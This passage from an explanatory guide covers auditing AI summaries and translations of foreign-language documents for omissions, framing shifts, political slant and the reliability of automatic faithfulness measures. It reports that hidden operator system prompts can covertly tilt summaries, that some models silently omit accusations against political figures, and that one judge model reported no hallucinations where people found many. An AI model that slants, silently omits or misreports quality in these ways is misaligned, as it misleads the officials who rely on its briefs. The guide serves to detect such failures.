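3. For each document, a program finds the highest cut-off that still keeps the share β. If the five important sentences score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and β is 80%, the cut-off is 0.6, which keeps four of them.
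4. The program sorts the 100 cut-offs. If α is 10%, it takes the tenth lowest and keeps every sentence in a new document that scores at least that much.

The guarantee is:

P(share of important sentences kept ≥ β) ≥ 1 − α

If the new document is like the samples, its cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions before, between and after the 100 sorted sample cut-offs. Only 10 of those positions are below the chosen threshold, so the chance of failure is 10/101, or just under 10%.

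The main assumption is that the new document is like the samples. Statisticians call such documents exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the new one in among the samples would not change the probabilities. If a threshold was set on French press releases, its guarantee does not extend to Khmer decrees, and it may not hold even for French press releases issued after a war has begun.

The guarantee also covers only what the people in the first step marked as important. If they didn't think to mark mines, the summary may omit them and still count as a success. Kuwahara and colleagues had a program or a model do the marking for several of their test collections, which is enough to test the mathematics but not to show that experts would be satisfied.

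The failure rate is also an average. With α at 10%, up to one document in ten may lose too much content, with no sign of which one. The failures could cluster in a single language if the model scores that language's sentences badly.

When the sources are in a foreign language, a person or a model must also translate the selected sentences. The guarantee covers only the selection, not later changes such as a translator dropping "at most" or a model rewriting the sentences to make them flow.

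The method has to keep many unimportant sentences to avoid losing important ones. Kuwahara and colleagues required it to keep at least 80% of the important sentences in at least 80% of documents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scorer, it could remove only 37% of the sentences in earnings calls, although just 10% of the sentences were important. It removed 49% from customer-service conversations in Chinese and 14% from conversations between doctors and patients. The result is too long to be a brief, but it could reduce the amount of text that a human translator has to work through.

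A second model can shorten the selection. In a test on earnings calls, GPT-4o mini rewrote the selected sentences with instructions to keep all the information. Coverage was lower than in the original selection, but much better than in equally short summaries that the same model wrote from the full transcript. When instructed to keep a given share of the important content from the full transcript, the model succeeded for only 55% to 70% of the documents.

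## Checking for changes of framing

A brief can pass the claim-by-claim check, contain every point that had to survive, and still leave its reader with a different impression from the one the source gives. Two checkers who ask themselves whether a brief is "slanted" may well disagree. They are more likely to agree on whether "could" has become "will". It therefore helps to divide framing into five parts and compare the source and the brief on each:

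- Certainty: hedges, conditions, and words such as "reportedly".
- Blame and agency: who acts, who suffers the action, and whether the sentence makes anyone responsible.
- Labels: the names for groups, places and events, such as "armed groups", "rebels" or "terrorists".
- Order of mention: what comes first, what comes last, and what sits next to what.
- Tone: the approval, alarm or contempt that word choice conveys. "Said", "admitted" and "complained" can all introduce the same remark.

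### The five parts in a brief

The Tarsel statement doesn't mention any violence, so it gives a checker little practice with blame. Suppose that it ended with one more sentence:

> Le poste est fermé depuis le 2 février, date à laquelle deux chauffeurs ont été tués lors d'échanges de tirs entre l'armée et des groupes armés.

In English:

> The crossing has been closed since 2 February, when two drivers were killed in exchanges of fire between the army and armed groups.

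Here is a brief of the longer statement:

> The Interior Ministry expects the Tarsel crossing to reopen to aid convoys on 14 March, for at most 40 trucks a day, if mine clearance on the access road is complete. The crossing has been closed since 2 February, when militants attacked the army and two drivers died. The regional prefect, Anna Velk, complained that reopening on 14 March would be premature.

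| Part | French | Brief | Shift | Faithful alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | *pourrait rouvrir* ("could reopen") | "expects" | A possibility has become a forecast | "says the crossing could reopen" |
| Blame and agency | *échanges de tirs entre l'armée et des groupes armés* | "militants attacked the army" | One side now started the fighting | "the army and armed groups exchanged fire" |
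| Labels | *des groupes armés* ("armed groups") | "militants" | A neutral term has become a hostile one | "armed groups" |
| Order of mention | The objection directly follows the date and the ceiling | The objection comes last, after the deaths | The dispute over the date looks like an afterthought | Move the objection up |
| Tone | *s'est opposée* ("opposed") | "complained" | An official's opposition sounds like grumbling | "opposed" |

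A careful claim-by-claim check would catch "expects" and "attacked", because the French contradicts or doesn't contain those claims. It would probably pass the other three. "Complained" is accurate enough for the logistics chief, but it may lead the diplomat to conclude that the prefect has little influence.

The last column is the most useful one for a checker. If someone can write an English version of about the same length that keeps the source's framing, the brief's version is an error and the checker should replace it. The checker should also record whether each shift makes the text more or less certain, and whether it favors the army or the armed groups. A hostile label in one brief may only be careless, but if twenty briefs in a row use hostile labels for the same side, the system is biased and whoever runs it needs to know.

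### Shifts that translation forces

Some changes of framing can't be avoided without adding words. The Persian slogan *marg bar Āmrikā* literally means "death to America", but Persian speakers also use *marg bar* as a formula for "down with". "Death to America" may sound more threatening than the speaker intended, while "down with America" leaves out the word "death". Place names can cause the same problem. If an Argentine ministry writes *Malvinas*, translating it as "Falklands" follows ordinary English usage but drops a territorial claim. The remedy in both cases is a note, such as "the Falklands (*Malvinas* in the original)". Notes take up space, so they are best kept for labels that could affect the decision.

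Other shifts seem forced by differences in grammar but can be avoided. A Japanese sentence can leave out who did something, while an English one normally needs a subject. A model may fill the gap with the most likely culprit, but the passive "the shop was set on fire" also leaves the culprit out. French newspapers use the conditional to report what they haven't confirmed. English has no such verb form, but "reportedly" has the same effect, so *deux chauffeurs auraient été tués* can be translated as "two drivers were reportedly killed".

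Staying close to the original wording can also change the framing. The Tarsel statement uses *indique*, which resembles "indicates". In official French, the word simply introduces what a ministry says, so "the ministry indicates" would make the announcement sound vaguer than it is.

### How often summaries change the tone

Tone is the easiest part of framing to measure at scale, because a program can label a text as positive, neutral or negative. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 interviews from the US broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, all in English. GPT-4o-mini labeled each source and each summary, and the researchers counted how often the labels differed.

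| Model | Product reviews | News interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

On average, about 22% of summaries changed the framing, but most of these changes were small. Fewer than 1% of the interview summaries and at most 4% of the review summaries switched between positive and negative. In the interviews, models turned neutral texts negative in 7% to 9% of cases and negative texts neutral in 9% to 13%, a slight drift towards neutral. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

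One of the published examples shows that a changed label can mean little. A customer likes a Samsung tablet's apps and price, complains about its storage and battery, and returns it. GPT-3.5's summary mentions the apps, storage, battery and return. The classifier called the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary leaves out some praise (the tablet is fast, light and attractive), but a shopper would learn from it that the customer returned the tablet, which is probably what matters most. Some of the 22% must be cases like this, where a mixed text is close to the line between two labels.

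The measure can also miss more important shifts. If a brief of the Tarsel statement swapped the ministry and the prefect, its tone would be the same.

Alessa and colleagues assumed that the changes affected people's choices, because older psychology experiments found that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. They did not test this, but they planned a study with users. The 22% measures how often labels changed in the output of older, mostly small models, not how many readers would decide differently.

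The same study measured which part of each source the summary emphasized by splitting the source into thirds and comparing the summary with each third. Between 4% and 8% of the summaries were clearly closer in meaning to the beginning than to the middle. That is a much weaker preference than Cunningham and colleagues found in parliamentary debates, perhaps because the texts in this study were far shorter.

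Prompting Llama 3 8B to be an unbiased summarizer and not to alter the sentiment barely helped. The rate of changed labels fell from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews and rose from 14.5% to 15.2% on reviews. Making negative words less likely during generation lowered the rate on reviews to 13.6%, but the share of summaries that leaned on the beginning of the review rose from 7.0% to 18.4%. None of the 18 remedies that the researchers tried improved every measure. Replacing a specific word, as in the last column of the Tarsel table, is more reliable than a general instruction to be fair.

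### Political slant in news summaries

*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models for political slant in a similar way. It used English-language news articles that AllSides, which rates the leanings of US media, had labeled left, center or right. Nine models summarized 1,000 of these articles in about 100 tokens each, under four instructions: to be faithful, to be centrist, to write from the left, and to write from the right. Gemini 3 Pro then labeled every summary. The table gives results for the five commercial models. Random guessing would match 33% of the labels.

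| Model | Told to be faithful: matches the article's label | Told to lean left: labeled left | Told to lean right: labeled right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6% | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9% | 51.9% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5% | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Grok 4 | 44.2% | 95.3% | 83.4% |

Even the "faithful" summaries matched the article's label less than half the time, and most of the rest were labeled center. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that models tend to make political text more centrist, possibly because safety training favors cautious language.

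That conclusion deserves much less confidence, because the judge was almost as inaccurate on the original articles. In a separate test on 12,000 full articles, Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the AllSides labels had a kappa of only 0.205. With equal numbers of left, center and right articles, that means about 47% correct, and Gemini also used "center" too often. The faithful summaries scored only about 3 to 6 points lower. Most of the apparent drift may therefore come from the judge rather than the summaries. A better test would have the same judge label each article and its own summary, as Alessa and colleagues did for tone, and count how often the two labels differ.

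If AI summaries do tend towards the center, they would make angry editorials sound measured. This would be a milder form of the reversals that Khanum and Bashir found in summaries of Urdu newspapers.

### Instructions and words that the reader never sees

The table's other two columns are firmer evidence because their differences are too large to blame on the judge. Changing the instruction made most of the commercial models write recognizably slanted summaries. The strength of the slant varied between models, but all of them leaned left more readily than right. The reader of a brief usually sees only the summary, not the instruction behind it.

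The person who commissions the brief types a request, but whoever runs the service can also give the model standing instructions, often called a system prompt, which it receives with every request. Roya Pakzad, who studies how AI systems behave in different languages, showed in the blog post *Don't Trust the Salt* (February 2026) that such instructions can tilt a summary of a human rights report without the reader knowing.

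Such an instruction doesn't have to ask for anything false. It might tell the model to use the government's own terms, to put the official explanation beside each allegation, and to open with areas of cooperation. Human rights reports often print the government's reply to the findings, which gives the model plenty of accurate material. The resulting brief could describe "security measures" and "continuing dialogue" when the report is mainly about deaths in custody. A checker could trace every sentence to a passage in the report and find nothing wrong. Comparing the brief's labels and order of topics with the report's would reveal the slant, as would checking the brief against a list of points it had to keep.

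The buyer of a summarizing service can ask to see its standing instructions. If the vendor refuses, the buyer can run a few documents through a second service with a plain request and compare the two briefs of each document on the five parts.

A second model may be unreliable for checking summaries across languages. Pakzad's *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026) describes tests of guardrails, programs that check a model's output against a written policy, on answers to questions from refugees and asylum seekers. The guardrails, themselves based on language models, gave different scores depending on whether the same policy was written in English or Farsi. A team that uses a model to check for slant should therefore give it the same instructions in two languages and see whether the results change.

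The wording of a request can bias the output even when nobody intends it to. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models to translate a recipe into the language of the "aggressor", "enemy", "colonizer" or "neighbor", without naming the language. "Neighbor" was the neutral comparison. They wrote the requests in 17 languages, used recipes for both national dishes and plain pancakes, and collected 15,680 responses.

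A human translator would ask which language the customer meant, but all eight models often picked one without asking. They seldom refused, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification more often than the others. Every model chose Russian at least some of the time when asked in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani, and the models chose Arabic when asked in Hebrew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 11 pairings of request language and target language, compared with 41 for DeepSeek v4 Flash and 42 for GLM-5. The models behaved most alike when the request used the word "neighbor" and least alike when it used "colonizer". Some explained their choice by referring to a war or an occupation, while Qwen 3.7 Plus rarely gave any reason.

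The experiment is exploratory. Gorovaia and colleagues report patterns without statistical tests, and GPT-4o did the coding. A model that picks Russian may only be repeating an association from its training data. The experiment also left out the target language, which nobody commissioning a brief would do. But official statements do use words like "the aggressor" without naming anyone. If a ministry condemns "the aggressor", a summarizer may name a country without any sign that it has guessed. The checker should treat every name in the brief that the source only implies as a separate claim. A faithful summary keeps "the aggressor" and adds the likely identity in brackets, marked as the summarizer's inference.

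The wording of the request also needs checking, because it can affect the framing of the summary. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, an audit of how AI models answer questions about Iran in Persian, found that the vocabulary of the prompt had an outsized effect on every model tested. An analyst who asks what a document says about "the protests and the government's response" supplies fewer labels than one who asks about "the regime's crackdown." The audit also traced much of the difference between models to the search engines behind them, so when a tool finds its own sources, the search results can affect the framing before any summary is written.

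There is less direct evidence on framing in translated political texts. Gorovaia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Levit and colleagues that found a leftward tilt in translations from Hebrew into English and a rightward tilt from English into Hebrew, though not in every model. They also cite a 2026 study by Smirnov, in which translations of a disputed civil-society document could make it look legitimate or illegitimate depending on whether the source text was in Russian or Ukrainian. This is a problem for readers of briefs because many organizations publish the same statement in two languages, and whoever gives it to the model may pick one without considering the difference.

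### Unequal treatment of parties and politicians

A system can also disadvantage some speakers by translating them less well. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) had five open models translate sentences from 2011 European Parliament speeches between 21 languages (420 language pairs). They scored the results against the official translations with BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and COMET, a trained model that estimates quality.

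Scores of this kind aren't comparable between language pairs, so the researchers compared ranks. Within each pair, the political group with the worst score got 0 points and the best of the eight got 7. They then averaged the points over all 420 pairs. If quality had nothing to do with politics, every group would average about 3.5. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B:

| Group | BLEU | COMET |
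|---|---|---|
| United Left/Nordic Green Left | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 5.08 | 5.47 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 3.81 | 1.06 |
| Liberals | 4.73 | 5.16 |
| European People's Party (center-right) | 4.65 | 5.81 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 3.33 | 4.32 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy | 3.33 | 3.44 |
| Members outside any group | 2.00 | 2.40 |

All five models favored the same three large mainstream groups over the outsiders, rather than favoring the left or the right. This differs from Cunningham and colleagues' summaries, in which the Claude models covered left-of-center parties more fully.

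Ranks exaggerate small differences, however. One model's BLEU scores for translation into English ranged only from 39.8 out of 100 for the worst-placed group to 41.6 for the best, a gap few readers would notice. The Greens' rank also depends heavily on the measure used. The subject of the speech had a separate effect on scores, and neither measure distinguishes a clumsy phrase from a changed stance. Lerner and Yvon ask for human judgments before anyone acts on the result. Until those are available, the result is a reason to check outsiders' speeches a little more closely, but not evidence that models distort their positions.

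What a model leaves out can depend on whom the text is about. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. They looked for refusals and for silent omissions. If at least 80% of the models linked a person to a crime such as genocide, or credited the person with advancing a human right, they counted a description without that point as an omission.

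Refusals made up about 3% of responses, and their pattern differed by model. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about others. Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most about people from the United States and other developed countries.

A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures, but its descriptions of them often left out points that the other models included. That finding is based on very few people, since the models agreed on a crime for only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures. The models with the most omissions, Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude, also gave shorter answers, which may explain part of the result. The main omission results are for English prompts,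 and all the models date from 2024.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, reports in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* that some of the most widely used models, from American companies as well as DeepSeek, were significantly less likely to criticize governments that restrict free expression.

Both studies tested what models write from memory or on request, so neither gives a rate for briefs. Nobody seems to have checked whether models also drop such accusations when summarizing a document that contains them. A team that works on a politically sensitive country can test this by having models from different countries write briefs of a few documents that contain serious accusations against that country's leaders, then checking whether the briefs mention them. If four out of five briefs mention an accusation, the fifth needs a closer look, but if all five leave it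 out, the team can find the omission only by checking the source.

### The objection that no summary is neutral

A skeptic could say that these checks look for a summary without framing, which doesn't exist. A summarizer that keeps three points out of ten frames the document by choosing them. Human analysts also frame what they summarize, as do the ministries and newspapers that write the sources. The checker's own opinions may also influence the decision that "armed groups" is more faithful than "militants".

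Much of this is true, and it is a good reason to distrust any vendor who promises neutral summaries. But faithfulness doesn't require neutrality. A faithful brief of a furious editorial has to report the fury, even if a calm, balanced version would sound more neutral. If the ministry itself had written "terrorists", the brief should use that word too, in quotation marks and attributed to the ministry.

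The selection of points is harder to defend this way, because nothing in a source determines which three of its ten points matter most. The note about the decision helps because it gives a reason for the choice that others can check. For example, putting the 40-truck ceiling ahead of the prefect's objection is reasonable in a summary for the logistics chief, but questionable in one for the diplomat.

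A checker can also measure tilt without agreement on what a perfect brief would look like. Suppose the checker finds 40 changes of certainty in a month's briefs. If 20 strengthen the source's claims and 20 weaken them, the system is error-prone but not tilted. If 35 strengthen them, the system is overstating its sources, and the officials who read the briefs are probably too confident. A tester can also look for tilt by swapping the actors in a test document. In the sentence about the drivers, the tester could make the army and the armed groups trade places, or replace them with the forces of two real countries, and see whether one side keeps "attacking" while the other "responds".

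Documents published in several languages are especially useful for checking foreign-language briefs. The United Nations, for example, publishes its resolutions in six official languages, so a team can have the same system write an English brief from each of the French, Russian and Arabic versions and compare the three on certainty, blame, labels, order and tone. The official versions sometimes differ slightly, so someone who reads the languages has to check any discrepancy before attributing it to the model. Running the system several times on each version shows how much its wording varies by chance. The comparison won't reveal a slant that the model introduces in every language, so at least one brief still has to be checked against its source.

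## Automatic measures of faithfulness across languages

An office that produces hundreds of briefs a week can't check every claim by hand. Programs can quickly score every brief for faithfulness, and vendors quote these scores when they sell a system. A score's meaning depends on what the program compares the brief with.

| Family | Compares the brief with | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | A reference summary written by a person | A reference in the language of the brief |
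| Embedding similarity | Usually a reference summary | A model that turns the meaning of a text into numbers |
| Entailment | Passages from the source | A model that can tell whether one text follows from another, even in a different language |
| Question answering | Answers taken from the source | Programs that write and answer questions in both languages |
| LLM judge | The source | Written criteria and a model that reads both languages |
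| Fact list | Points extracted from the source | A good list, usually with grades of importance |

Researchers test a measure by comparing its scores with those of human graders. They often report a correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. For yes-or-no verdicts, they may use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful sentences that the measure passes and the share of unfaithful sentences that it catches. A measure that passes every sentence gets 50%, even if nearly all the sentences are faithful.

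Most of these tests use summaries in the same language as the source, so their results are only a rough guide to how a measure would perform on an English brief of a French or Chinese document.

### Word overlap and embedding similarity

ROUGE, the most common overlap measure, counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with the reference. If the reference is "The crossing could reopen on 14 March", the summary "The crossing will reopen on 14 March" shares six of its seven words and scores 0.86 out of 1, although it drops the hedge. "Trucks may be able to cross again from 14 March" keeps the hedge but shares only "14" and "March", so it scores 0.24.

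The reference summary can also be wrong. *Leveraging Entailment Judgements in Cross-Lingual Summarisation* (Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) reports that manual checks of multilingual and cross-lingual collections found content the document didn't support in about 30% of the reference summaries. Many of these collections come from websites, and one pairs the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article in one language with the body of the article in another. A brief scored against such a reference loses points for correctly leaving out the unsupported content.

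An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual words, which gives a paraphrase more credit than ROUGE does. But comparing embeddings can miss a change from "could reopen" to "will reopen", because the phrases are close in meaning, or a swap of two speakers, because the topic stays the same. Some embedding models place several languages on the same scale, so a program can compare an English text directly with a French one. The speaker-by-speaker scoring of parliamentary debates depended on such a model, and may have penalized lower-resource languages as a result.

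*Beyond N-Grams* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) tested both families in eight languages. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro summarized each news article in its own language, and the researchers damaged a third of the summaries to get a wider range of quality. Speakers of each language then rated how completely the summaries covered the main ideas. The table shows the correlation between those ratings and five automatic scores.

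| Measure | Chinese, Yoruba | Japanese, Turkish | Spanish, Ukrainian | Arabic, Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (single words) | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.08 | −0.20 |
| ROUGE-1 (pieces of words) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| BERTScore, multilingual | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| COMET | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

COMET, which was trained on human ratings of translations, did best in every column, but even a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in human ratings. The raters agreed only moderately with one another.

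In Arabic and Hebrew, summaries with higher ROUGE scores tended to get lower ratings. A single written word in these languages can contain several grammatical parts, so a small change in form prevents a match. Splitting words into pieces turned the correlation positive. Pooling the two languages may explain part of the negative correlation, because raters gave the Hebrew summaries higher scores than the Arabic ones. However, Mondshine and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a negative correlation in Hebrew alone.

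An English brief avoids this problem with word forms, but subject matter still affects its score. *Preserving What Matters*, by Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow, reports that ROUGE scores were about twice as high for summaries of government reports as for equally good summaries of earnings calls. Two vendors' average scores therefore can't be compared unless both used the same documents.

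### Entailment

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates how likely it is that the first, if true, makes the second true. To check a brief, a program pairs each sentence with passages from the source, so no one has to write a reference summary. The French *pourrait rouvrir* entails "could reopen" but not "will reopen", so a good model would pass the first translation and flag the second.

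Qiu, Ziser and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to extend such checks to other languages with mFACT, described in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation*. They used four existing English measures to score English news summaries against their articles. They then took the highest- and lowest-scoring pairs as examples of faithful and hallucinated summaries, translated them into six languages with Google Translate, and trained a classifier in each language to tell the two groups apart.

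The classifiers were right about 95% of the time on translated pairs they hadn't seen. This is limited evidence of their accuracy, because the test contained only extreme cases and its labels came from the English measures. When people compared summaries of nine documents in each of six languages (Chinese, French, Hindi, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese), the correlation between mFACT and their preferences was 0.45. This figure pools the languages, so it doesn't show whether mFACT worked equally well in all of them.

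A plain entailment model did much worse. Its correlation with people's preferences was 0.22, low enough to be due to chance, and it classified only 8% of the faithful translated pairs as faithful. Qiu and colleagues concluded that judging faithfulness is a different task from judging entailment.

Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini's results suggest another explanation, that the model has to be given the right passages. They tested entailment between source documents in French, German, Czech and Chinese and summaries in English, the direction an English brief requires. Bilingual speakers had marked 238 summary sentences as supported or unsupported. The table shows how well four methods reproduced those labels, on a scale up to 100.

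| Evidence given to the model | French | German | Czech | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 61.9 | 72.9 | 63.4 | 61.5 |
| The best single sentence | 73.4 | 80.3 | 68.3 | 65.4 |
| A fixed number of sentences | 80.3 | 76.4 | 70.9 | 58.6 |
| As many sentences as needed | 78.5 | 83.8 | 79.2 | 69.6 |

Giving the model a few relevant sentences worked far better than giving it the whole document. A summary sentence often combines facts from several places, which is probably why letting the number of sentences vary worked best on average. Chinese had the lowest score with every method, although French was almost as low when the model read the whole document.

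The unsupported sentences in this test mostly added information that was not in the document. The results therefore don't show whether entailment models detect a dropped "at most" or a changed verb. They also give no natural cut-off between faithful and unfaithful summaries. Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini point out that a score of 0.5 might separate the two in one collection but not in another, so a team has to set the threshold using documents like its own.

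People also found the task hard. Annotators rated the faithfulness of 20 model-written summaries for each of two language pairs, and their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.27 for French into English and 0.15 for Chinese into English. The researchers suspect that the annotators used the rating scale differently. This disagreement limits how closely any automatic measure can match their ratings.

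### Question answering

A program can also turn each statement in the brief into a question, look for the answer in the source, and compare it with the brief's answer. QAFactEval, one of the four English measures behind mFACT, works this way. To check for omissions, a program can take questions from the source and look for the answers in the brief. People can do the same with a table of questions and answers.

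The result depends on which questions are asked. If a brief says that Tarsel would admit "at least 40 trucks" when the source gives 40 as the maximum, the question "How many trucks a day?" gets the answer "40" from both texts and misses the error. "Is 40 the minimum or the maximum?" would catch it, but only if the program generates that question. "When might the crossing reopen?" can also miss an error, because "might" supplies the hedge that the brief may have dropped.

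Fahimi and colleagues give some evidence that this approach can be lenient. They scored summaries of 445 English contracts on whether they answered the main questions and whether they conveyed the main facts. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.75 on questions and 0.50 on facts, and every other model also scored higher on questions. A question counted as answered if the summary gave the reader enough information to answer it, whereas a fact had to be clearly conveyed. Neither score had been tested against human graders in any language.

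### How well LLM judges agree with people

An LLM judge receives the source, the summary and written criteria, and returns a rating or a verdict, often with a reason. It works in languages that lack the tools other measures need. ROUGE, for example, needs a program to split text into words, and many languages have no well-established one. For this reason, *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* relied on an LLM judge to compare translation routes.

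Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, measured how closely four judges agreed with people on English and Chinese summaries of 150 documents in six fields, including news, medicine and meetings. The table shows the judges' correlations with human scores for faithfulness and completeness, the latter being the share of important facts that a summary contains.

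| Judge | Faithfulness, English | Faithfulness, Chinese | Completeness, English | Completeness, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

All four judges were less reliable on faithfulness in Chinese than in English. Chinese is an easy case, since models have a lot of Chinese text to learn from and the documents were translations from English. These judges are old, and newer ones may do better, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a figure for English applies to another language.

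The study also found a reason to distrust some human labels. In an older English dataset, graders saw one model's verdict before giving their own, and 95% of their mistakes matched that verdict. An automatic judge tested on such labels can look accurate because the graders copied a model. Min and colleagues instead showed graders one argument that a sentence was faithful and another that it wasn't. The balanced accuracy of these graders' labels, measured against two experts, was 93%, compared with 80% for the older dataset.

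Judge models may also rate their own summaries differently than other judges do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own more favorably, while Llama rated its own less favorably. It is safer to use a judge from another company.

Smaller judges can perform nearly as well as larger ones with training. In *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) had a model generate its own training examples. It summarized a document, wrote an altered version that contradicted the original, and summarized that too. Sentences from the second summary served as examples of unfaithful text. The judge compared sentences from both summaries with the original document, and the researchers trained it on the judgments it got right. They repeated the process several times.

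The table shows the balanced accuracy of Gemma 2 9B before and after this training, next to a model eight times its size.

| Language | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 9B, trained | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76.3% | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| French | 72.1% | 74.3% | 75.6% |
| German | 67.9% | 70.6% | 76.1% |
| Hindi | 69.1% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Spanish | 73.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Arabic | 72.8% | 72.0% | 76.7% |
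| Italian | 81.5% | 85.0% | 85.6% |

Only the Arabic and Italian tests used summaries, and the Italian ones were machine translations of English data. The other five tests used answers a model wrote from retrieved documents. The rows therefore can't show in which language faithfulness is hardest to judge.

Training on English alone gave the best average results across all the languages, better than training on a mixture. Translating the test material into English before judging it lowered accuracy in nine of twelve tests in German, Spanish and French, but raised it in all four tests in Hindi, which the models handled less well. A judge should therefore normally read the original source, with a translation as an aid where the model is weak in the language.

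The measured hallucination rate can depend heavily on which model judges the summaries. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score 1,000 Bengali summaries by a small model. GPT-5.2 found hallucinations in none of them, and Claude found them in 25.5%. Five people reviewed 100 summaries on which the judges disagreed and sided with Claude in 84% of cases. GPT-5.2 had given high marks even to summaries with small factual inconsistencies. A vendor that used only GPT-5.2 could have truthfully reported that it measured no hallucinations in these summaries.

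Judges can agree with each other, or give the same answers across languages, and still be wrong. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) tested how consistently a judge answered the same questions in different languages. The judge was most consistent on the set where its accuracy was second lowest (56%), and much less consistent on the set where it was most accurate (74%). These were general test questions, not summaries, but a judge of summaries could also make the same mistake in every language.

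LLM judges are also sometimes inconsistent across languages. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) found that judges' rankings of models for coherence differed between Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, even though the researchers generated the dialogues in the same way in each language.

Prompting advice doesn't transfer reliably from one LLM judge to another. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the same strategy gave Gemma the closest agreement with human ratings of translations (a correlation of 0.46) and Aya the weakest (0.22). The study had no human ratings for summaries in its lower-resource languages. This gap is common, and *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists other studies in which nobody compared the judge's ratings with human ones. In studies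 that did, agreement could be low. DeepSeek-V3's ratings of summaries of legal decisions had a correlation of 0.26 with human ratings, and only 0.07 for qualities such as clarity.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports uneven results from four factuality measures on summaries of EU legal texts in 24 languages. Scores were generally higher for better-resourced languages. Unless people have checked the measures in each language, a low score for Maltese, for instance, could mean either that the summaries are worse or that the measure works less well in Maltese.

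A single score for a whole summary also doesn't show where the errors are. *Averaging Bias* (2026) tested language models as judges of individual sentences from English summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29%. At these rates, even Qwen3-32B would misjudge at least one sentence in a ten-sentence brief, on average. A team can still use such verdicts to decide which sentences a person should check first.

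### Scores that can't rank models

A judge's scores may be too high to be useful. Fahimi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge screenshot summaries in ten languages. On a scale where 10 means no hallucination, its average scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were all between 9.95 and 10.00. The scores could not rank the three models or show in which languages they made more mistakes.

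The scores may be high because the summaries contained almost no inventions. The sources were short, and all the languages were widely used. Or the judge may have missed errors, as GPT-5.2 did in Bengali. Nobody checked these summaries by hand, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Asking a judge to choose the better of two summaries keeps it from giving everything a ten, but doesn't show whether the better one is good enough.

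Average hallucination scores, where lower means more hallucination, fell from nearly 10 to between 3.6 and 7.0 when the models had to cover two related English documents in 100 words. This drop is weak evidence that compression makes models invent things, because Fahimi and colleagues read 30 of the low-scoring summaries and found that the judge's method caused most of the problem. The judge had compared each summary with a reference of 450 to 600 words and treated missing details as unsupported claims. For example, one summary said that a permit program "was amended", which the judge could mark down because the reference gave the number and year of the law.

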